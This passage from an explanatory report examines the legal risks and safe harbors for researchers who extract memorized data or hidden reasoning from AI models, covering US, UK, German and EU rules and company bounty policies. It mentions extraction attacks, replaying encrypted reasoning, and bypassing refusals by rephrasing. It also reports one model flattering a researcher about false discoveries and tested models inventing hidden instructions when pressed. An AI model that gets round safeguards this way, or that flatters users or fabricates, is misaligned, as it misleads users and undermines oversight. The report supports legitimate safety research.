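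*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the closest case to extraction research. Academics wanted to create fake accounts on job websites, against the sites' terms, to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. They sued the government because they feared prosecution. A federal judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case because the academics no longer risked prosecution under it. The ruling helps a researcher who uses a valid account for a forbidden experiment, but other courts don't have to follow it.

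The Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) binds every American court. A police officer had searched a license plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because the CFAA covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them, not people who misuse the parts they may enter. Henderson and Lemley conclude that a company can no longer bring a CFAA claim against a user of a public website merely for breaching the site's terms. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can close off part of a system or whether a contract can too.

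Scholars disagree about whether using a prompt to get past a model's safeguards violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that using a prompt to bypass a restriction written into the software is access without authorization, even if the user is allowed to use the model in other ways. Siva Kumar, Albert and Penney examine how the Act applies to several types of attack in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, and Henderson and Lemley cite them among those who think some attacks could create liability. Henderson and Lemley call the argument for liability a stretch, because the user hasn't stolen a password or broken any code and has only asked a question that the model answered.

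Their argument is convincing for the repeated-word attack, in which an ordinary customer typed ordinary text into the text box. It is weaker for the replay of encrypted reasoning from a stranger's session. The provider had encrypted that text to keep every customer from reading it, so a court could more easily treat it as off limits.

A ban also changes the researcher's legal position. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. The court reached this decision even though users had willingly shared their passwords with the company. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban, as Southen did, could face a similar claim. The provider would have a harder case if the researcher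 had received only an automated email about one account.

Researchers who automate their experiments probably can't shift responsibility to the maker of their software. Perplexity made an AI agent that shopped on Amazon for its users. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The judges were deciding whether Amazon was likely to win, so this is not a final judgment. By the same logic, a researcher who sends an agent to query a model is the one accessing the model.

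The Justice Department reduced the risk of prosecution in 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy, as Longpre and colleagues quote it, covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, who take care to avoid harm, and who use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. Testing whether a model leaks phone numbers fits that description well, but testing whether it has memorized a novel fits less well, particularly when the provider classifies memorization as model behavior and not as a security flaw. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing or a state from prosecuting under its own laws, and a later administration could withdraw it.

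### Britain and Germany

British law gives researchers less certainty. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to use a computer to access programs or data while knowing that the access is unauthorized. Access is unauthorized if whoever controls it has not consented to access of that kind. A provider could argue that its terms define what it consents to, and that it never agreed to let anyone extract its training data. A researcher could reply that the provider sold her an account to send prompts to the model, and that she did only that.

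The 1990 Act has no defense for security research, and the CyberUp Campaign, a group of security companies, has lobbied for one for years. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a defense for people who find and report vulnerabilities within certain limits. Whether that would help extraction researchers depends on the wording, since a model's ability to recite a novel may not count as a vulnerability.

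Section 202a of the German criminal code covers people who overcome special protection to get at data that was not meant for them, so a breach of contract alone is not enough for liability under it. Training a model to refuse is a much less clear example of special protection than encryption. It might count, or a court might consider it too easy to get around.

A German case from outside AI shows that good intentions may not be a defense. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for using a password he found in a company's software to look at its database. The database exposed the data of many online shoppers, and he had helped to report the leak. That November, the justice ministry published a draft law to protect people who look for security gaps in order to report them, but the governing coalition collapsed the same week, before parliament could vote on it.

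### Copyright law and the circumvention of safeguards

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law, forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc. A provider could try to apply it to extraction by arguing that the model contains copyrighted books, that its training to refuse controls access to them, and that a prompt that defeats the refusal circumvents that control.

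Henderson and Lemley think this argument would probably fail. Users can get past a model's refusals by arguing or by rephrasing a request in the past tense, and sometimes do so by accident, so the refusals hardly resemble a lock. The provider would also have to claim that its model stores copyrighted books, which authors are trying to prove against it in other cases.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention, on the advice of the Copyright Office. Security researchers already have one. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss requested another for research on AI systems, and the Justice Department supported the idea of an exemption. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported that the request failed.

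The reasons for refusing the exemption were more favorable to researchers than the refusal itself. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) took the view that getting around a model's guardrails, by prompting or fine-tuning, is not circumvention, so researchers didn't need an exemption for it. The Office also concluded that researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption could not change. A provider could still close the account of a researcher who had done nothing illegal.

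The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that had asked for this clarification, was pleased with it, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains why. But the Office's view protects researchers less than a binding exemption would have, because a judge might interpret the law differently.

The next round is under way. Petitions were due by August 24, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On October 28, the Office grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes. It also said it would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine more closely. The AI request failed in 2024, so there is no AI research exemption to renew, and a new one would have to be in one of the ten classes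 or wait for the next cycle. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The resulting exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### *The New York Times* and the "hacking" of ChatGPT

*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. Its complaint included an exhibit of articles that GPT-4 had reproduced almost word for word. Two months later, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case and accused the newspaper of having "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products".

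In its motion to dismiss the New York Times's copyright suit, OpenAI said that the newspaper had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to produce its evidence, had exploited a bug that OpenAI had promised to fix, and had used deceptive prompts that violated the terms of use (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit*, 2024). OpenAI made these claims to challenge the evidence and did not sue the newspaper over the prompts. It also did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) noted.

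The newspaper answered that it had only used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024), it said GPT-4 would continue with the rest of an article when given the first few words or sentences. It also objected that OpenAI was treating the act of detecting copying as the wrongdoing.

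Both sides may have described the prompts accurately. A short opening can be enough to extract an article, even if it takes thousands of attempts to find articles for which this works. The number of attempts helps in estimating how often ordinary users would see copied articles, but a high number isn't evidence against memorization, because matches that long can't be lucky guesses.

In March 2025, Judge Sidney Stein narrowed the lawsuit but let the main copyright claims go ahead (OPB, *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*, 2025). OpenAI's accusation did not end the case, and the court is not known to have ruled on whether the newspaper broke the terms. The court has since dealt with other disputes, and in August 2026 it refused to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* revise their claims that Microsoft had contributed to infringement by others (Lidgett,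 *NYT, Daily News Blocked From Recasting Some AI Claims*, 2026).

OpenAI now relies on evidence about ordinary use. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarizes an October brief in which the company said its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in a sample of 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a billion chats would contain about 1,200 such outputs. The figure is weak evidence of how much text the model has memorized, since alignment training can hide memorized text from ordinary users.

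The publishers asked the court for sanctions that could stop OpenAI from using the sample. Moreno (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* that OpenAI denied violating an order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its ability to search for copyrighted material.

Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In their brief, the publishers argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer users' questions is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). OpenAI cites 20 supporting briefs from outside parties, including one from the U.S. government (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). The publishers say the case covers 10.8 million works. As of November 2, 2026, the court had not yet ruled.

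## What protection can researchers get?

A company can reduce these risks by offering a safe harbor, which is a promise not to punish good-faith research. A legal safe harbor protects against lawsuits, and a technical one protects against account suspensions. Companies that offer any protection usually offer the legal kind, although researchers are much more likely to lose an account than to face a lawsuit.

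### The 2024 proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise both kinds of protection. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would agree not to sue researchers over good-faith tests under laws such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The promise would cover research into any flaw in the system, so a test for memorized phone numbers would qualify even if the company didn't consider memorization a security problem.

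A company can't make promises for prosecutors, so the proposal also asked governments for guidance on criminal law and, where necessary, new legislation. The abstract used the word "indemnifying", which usually means covering someone's legal costs. *Position*, the peer-reviewed version (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), changed this to "protecting", which fits better because the proposal asks companies not to sue but doesn't ask them to pay.

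In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect private data, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and follow established practice on when to tell the company and when to publish. Anyone who met these conditions would qualify, whatever their job or degree, and in a dispute would have to justify their conduct in court. Longpre and colleagues considered it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether someone acted in good faith.

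Researchers' accounts are harder to protect, because a provider has to decide whether to block suspicious traffic as it arrives. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let universities, nonprofits and government bodies approve researchers in advance. Each institution would receive its own API keys, choose who could use them and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data.

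A company that wants to keep this control could instead commit to an appeals process. It would publish its criteria, answer within a fixed time and give reasons, and ideally the reviewers would be independent.

The 2024 paper also compared the policies of seven companies. The table shows four of its eight measures.

| Company in 2024 | Researcher access program | Bug bounty | Safe harbor | Appeals process |
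|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Google | No | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic | Partial | No | Partial | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Partial | No |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Partial | No |
| Inflection | No | No | No | Partial |
| Midjourney | No | No | No | Partial |

The paper's text credits companies with more protections than its table does, listing Google among those with a safe harbor and Anthropic among those with a bug bounty. According to both the text and the table, no company fully protected research. Longpre and colleagues also knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't check those cases.

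### What has changed since

Before the proposal came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". In its November 2025 bounty rules, OpenAI still promises protection for "model issues research", but by then its usage policies also banned unsolicited safety testing.

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that Anthropic was testing an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. According to the article, no technology company then had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic now runs two bounty programs, but it has kept the clause that Longpre and colleagues most wanted companies to drop, which gives it "final and sole discretion" over who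 is acting in good faith.

Google has added a reward program for its AI products. A Knight First Amendment Institute post noted that Cohere already allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" in 2024, but Cohere made no explicit legal promise. Meta, Inflection and Midjourney are not known to have added a safe harbor for extraction research.

Despite these changes, no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation as of February 2025, and company policies often discouraged such evaluation, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

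### One retest, four companies

Suppose a doctoral student reads that a provider has patched an extraction attack and wants to know whether the patch works. She doesn't want to ask the provider first, because it could then block her exact prompts or delay the study. She will use her own paid account and report any failure before she publishes.

| | Does the promise cover lawsuits? | Does it cover account bans? | Does it reach extraction attacks? | Must the researcher stay silent? |
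|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes, if she follows the bounty rules | Not clearly | Yes, as "model issues research" | Until OpenAI authorizes publication, with a target of 90 days |
| **Anthropic** | Yes, if Anthropic decides she acted in good faith | No | Tests of the model are excluded; flaws in the API's code may qualify | Until Anthropic confirms in writing, with no time limit |
| **Google** | Indirectly, because tests within its programs don't break its rules | Only through the same exemption | If the training data is sensitive and not public, or the attack copies a confidential model exactly | Google asks for reasonable notice |
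| **Microsoft** | Yes, within its bounty programs | Only through a limited waiver of its rules | Probably, since its severity guide lists training data reconstruction and model stealing | Until Microsoft has fixed the flaw |

**OpenAI** gives the student the best argument for testing what a model has memorized, but its rules are confusing. It tells researchers to test only in-scope systems and puts the content of model answers "strictly out of scope", yet it promises a safe harbor for research on model issues. These rules are consistent if ChatGPT is an in-scope system and OpenAI just doesn't pay for reports about the content of its answers. The bounty rules also override OpenAI's other agreements, so the student could argue that the bounty rules permit her test despite the ban on unsolicited safety testing.

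It is less clear whether OpenAI could still close her account. OpenAI based its policy on disclose.io, a project that publishes standard safe harbor wording. Under the usual template, a company waives any terms of use that would interfere with the research. If OpenAI's waiver is equally broad, banning her for breaking one of those terms would contradict it, but an automated system could still suspend her first.

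OpenAI also requires testers to stop when someone else's data appears, so the researcher would have to end the retest if the model's first answer contained a stranger's phone number. She could avoid this by testing with public text such as *The Raven*, but then she wouldn't learn whether the patch protects private data.

The rule on silence also means that the public will tend to hear about successful patches sooner than failed ones, even if every researcher follows the rules. If the patch holds, the student has found no vulnerability and can publish at once, but if it fails, she must wait for OpenAI's permission.

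**Anthropic**'s legal promise applies only to research that follows its disclosure policy, which excludes adversarial testing of models. A student who tries to make Claude recite a novel is therefore probably not covered. The company also invites people to email it about safety problems, but that invitation carries no separate legal protection.

She is in a better position if she wants to retest whether encrypted reasoning can be replayed, because that flaw would be in the API's code. The rules require her to do no more than prove the flaw exists, and she could do that by replaying one harmless block between two of her own accounts. But Anthropic also requires bounty participants to label their accounts and requests, so it could see who was testing even if she hadn't asked permission.

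Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over qualifying research, but it doesn't mention account bans. If it later changes its policy, the old version still applies, but only to flaws a researcher has already reported.

Google's exemption for tests within its programs is hard to rely on in advance, because the student can't know whether the model will reveal sensitive data until she runs the attack. If the model outputs a famous poem instead, Google could decide that her test was outside the program.

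**Microsoft** makes broader legal promises, which closely resemble those of GitHub, the code-hosting company it owns. GitHub won't sue over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy or report them to the police. It also treats research that follows the policy as authorized under computer-crime law, waives claims over bypassing its technical protections, and allows limited exemptions from its site rules. Because these promises cover honest mistakes, a researcher who misreads one condition doesn't automatically lose her protection. But Microsoft can't waive another company's rights, so its promise wouldn't settle a dispute with OpenAI over an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts.

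The four companies all seem unlikely to sue the student over a small, careful retest, but none clearly promises to leave open the account she would need to finish it.

### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026 as a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim. The promise covers only AI systems that the customer owns or controls.

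According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* help page, the framework covers tests of model behavior, unintended outputs and ways around safety measures, so it fits extraction research much better than a safe harbor written for websites. Support against claims from third parties could also matter, for example if a publisher objected to a study in which a model reproduced the publisher's books.

The framework meets several of the demands from 2024. HackerOne says that protection should apply before a researcher submits a report. The company and the researcher should try to agree on what counts as good faith, and if they can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. The company can't withdraw protection because of a disagreement. Under these rules, the student could start her retest without asking, and a provider couldn't decide on its own that she had acted in bad faith.

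The exemption from the terms of service weakens the case for banning a researcher, but the framework includes no explicit promise to keep accounts open. Adopting the framework also doesn't change what a company's bounty program covers, so if the program still excludes model answers, it may be unclear whether a test for memorized text is protected.

Adoption is also voluntary. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers must opt in to the AI version. When HackerOne launched the AI framework, it listed Anthropic as a customer but named no AI developer as an adopter. The AI safe harbor field is empty in HackerOne's records of Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy and of a closed Anthropic disclosure program, although the closed program had the older safe harbor. An empty field doesn't prove that Anthropic rejected the framework, but no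 public evidence shows that Anthropic adopted it.

OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd, HackerOne's competitor, so it can't adopt the promise just by changing a HackerOne setting. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to a request for comment. Companies can use the framework's wording, but researchers can rely on it only when testing a company that has adopted it.

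### Proving who you are

Providers also offer access to people they have vetted, and approved researchers may get free use of a model or fewer restrictions. Vetting may involve an identity document, an application or an invitation.

In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, Matthew Green describes having to verify his identity while using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to run his experiments. Codex interrupted his work until he visited an OpenAI site for trusted cybersecurity users and uploaded pictures of his driver's license.

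Even after OpenAI had verified Green, its Codex refused to help him extract the models' hidden instructions, as did Anthropic's Claude Code. He switched to Kimi 2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which did not refuse. Kimi was good at designing experiments, but it congratulated him on discoveries that turned out to be false. The models he was testing had no hidden instructions when he used them through the API, and made some up when he pressed them.

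Green's experience shows that the main advantage of an identity check is speed. He spent about 20 hours on the project, most of it over a weekend, so he can't have waited long for approval. A check also gives the provider someone to hold responsible and makes it more expensive to create thousands of false accounts. But OpenAI verified Green's identity without approving his experiment, and someone planning a dishonest test could pass the same check with a valid driver's license.

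Selected researchers can get model access as well as an identity check. Anthropic gives participants accepted into its model safety bounty free access to a version of its latest model with the same safeguards that customers face. The program pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, but it covers dangerous biological information, not extraction.

Its secrecy rules would be particularly awkward for someone retesting a patch, who could tell Anthropic that a fix had failed but might never be able to tell the company's customers. Participants may not reveal a vulnerability without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved it. Anthropic may publish any data that participants submit and keep it indefinitely.

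OpenAI also selects a network of outside testers through an application process. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI commissions the tests and decides which researchers to use, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. This lets OpenAI bring in specialists quickly, but the company still chooses what they test.

OpenAI also requires researchers to apply for its safety bounty. The bounty is one of the few routes explicitly open to the result the student is looking for in her retest of hidden reasoning, but it helps much less with memorized text.

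Free credits solve a smaller problem, since many university teams can afford cheap experiments such as the repeated-word attack. Credits matter more for expensive studies, such as recovering the final layer of a model like GPT-3.5, but they don't help a researcher whose account the provider has closed.

Special access also creates a scientific problem, because the student wants to know what an ordinary customer can extract, and an approved account may have different limits or safeguards. Anthropic says its test version matches the public one, but an outsider can check this only by testing an ordinary account too. The student can use an approved account for a quick experiment but may need an ordinary account, which has no protection, for a convincing retest.

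The risk of relying on the provider depends on what the researcher might find. A company has more reason to help someone who discovers a bug it can fix in a week than to renew the access of someone who keeps showing that its model outputs private data. Longpre and colleagues worried that companies would favor researchers who shared their values, and they noted that applicants often received no explanation for a rejection, or no reply.

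Anthropic's research guidelines exclude residents of any country under United States sanctions, so a student in Tehran who found a flaw would not qualify for Anthropic's promise not to sue. Identity checks also rule out anonymous research, which someone might prefer if their employer sells services to the provider.

Requiring verified access is reasonable for tests that could directly help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. It adds much less safety when a researcher sends a few hundred requests to see whether a model reproduces a phone number from its training data, and the provider's control over who may check its claims is then harder to justify.

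### The European rule on retaliation

The European Union has the most specific public rule on how AI companies treat outside evaluators. It comes from the safety and security chapter of the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

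Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models after release. They also agree not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. The clause therefore covers both lawsuits and account bans, which makes it broader than the promises in the four companies' bounty rules. It applies as long as the evaluators:

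- don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless they have permission;
- don't intentionally access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and if they do come across such data, collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows;
- don't intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety and security;
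- don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others, although publishing under an agreed policy and timetable doesn't count as a threat;
- follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The procedure must not let the company delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only in exceptional cases, for example if publication would materially increase a systemic risk. Thirty business days is about six weeks, less than half the 90 days that extraction researchers usually allow. Anthropic's bounty rules set no limit on the delay, although the company could have a separate procedure for evaluators under the code.

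The clause covers only independent evaluators to whom a company gives access, and the company must publish the criteria it uses to select them. The doctoral student could apply, but the clause wouldn't cover her if she started without asking. Her subject might also fall outside the clause, because the code concentrates on risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, which would not normally include a model reciting novels.

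The code could help more with hidden reasoning. Where a model's step-by-step reasoning is available, signatories must include it in the access they give evaluators. An approved evaluator could therefore read the reasoning without an attack and compare it with the published summaries. Panfilov and colleagues could do this only by exploiting a flaw.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code in 2025. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the retaliation clause.

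Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers make it riskier for a company to ignore its commitments, but researchers still can't enforce the retaliation clause as law. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, and must consider the company's commitments under the code when it sets the amount. An evaluator who lost her account after an unwelcome report would have to persuade the Commission to act, and could still spend months without access. No public case shows how the Commission would respond.

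### American law

The United States has no comparable rule. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protection for security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. No federal law is known to have changed this since, or to require providers to restore a good-faith tester's account.

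Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applied to AI, and created its own framework without waiting for further guidance.

State laws have focused on people inside the companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It may cover an engineer who warns regulators about a model, but it doesn't cover a student with a customer account.

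### Attackers who claim to be researchers

The providers' strongest objection to a safe harbor is that attackers would use it too. Some attackers have already set up fraudulent accounts through Anthropic's educational and security research programs. If a provider exempted everyone who typed "university research" into a form, many attackers would soon claim to be researchers.

The objection is weak against a legal safe harbor. If protection depends on what someone did, a provider could still sue a competitor who secretly collected a model's outputs and trained on them. Longpre and colleagues argue that judging conduct afterwards would leave malicious users as exposed to legal action as before. An attacker might claim good faith in court, but would have to explain why they reported nothing and used thousands of false accounts.

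Accounts are different because a provider can't wait for a court while someone is copying its model. But it could pause the suspicious activity, ask for an explanation and restore access quickly if the answer is convincing. The student could send a dated research plan and show that her requests matched it. This would still interrupt her study, and the provider would need enough staff to read the replies, but a two-day pause would do much less damage than a permanent ban.

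Limiting the number of requests would also help. If a provider allowed each approved researcher 2,000 unusual requests, the student could retest even an attack that succeeds only 0.2% of the time. An attacker would need 6,500 approved identities to send the 13 million requests that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, but only 75 to send the 150,000 it attributed to DeepSeek, so limits work only if somebody also checks the applicants.

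One reason to let universities and nonprofits vet researchers is that a supervisor can confirm that a student exists and that her study is real, which a provider can't easily learn from her traffic. If each institution had its own API keys, the provider would also know whom to call when something looked wrong. The institution could approve a student's retest of a patch without telling the provider which patch she planned to check.

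However, an institution that has to answer for misuse might refuse a risky but useful experiment because one mistake could end everyone else's access. Longpre and colleagues also warned that companies might choose only a few partners and leave out their critics. They suggested that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that shares computing resources with researchers, help choose the partners. They also suggested that the partners include nonprofits and universities abroad.

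People outside institutions, such as the artist Reid Southen, would still need another form of protection. Advance approval would have required him to find an organization to vouch for him before he had any Midjourney images to show it. With a fair appeals process, he could have presented his images and asked for his account back.
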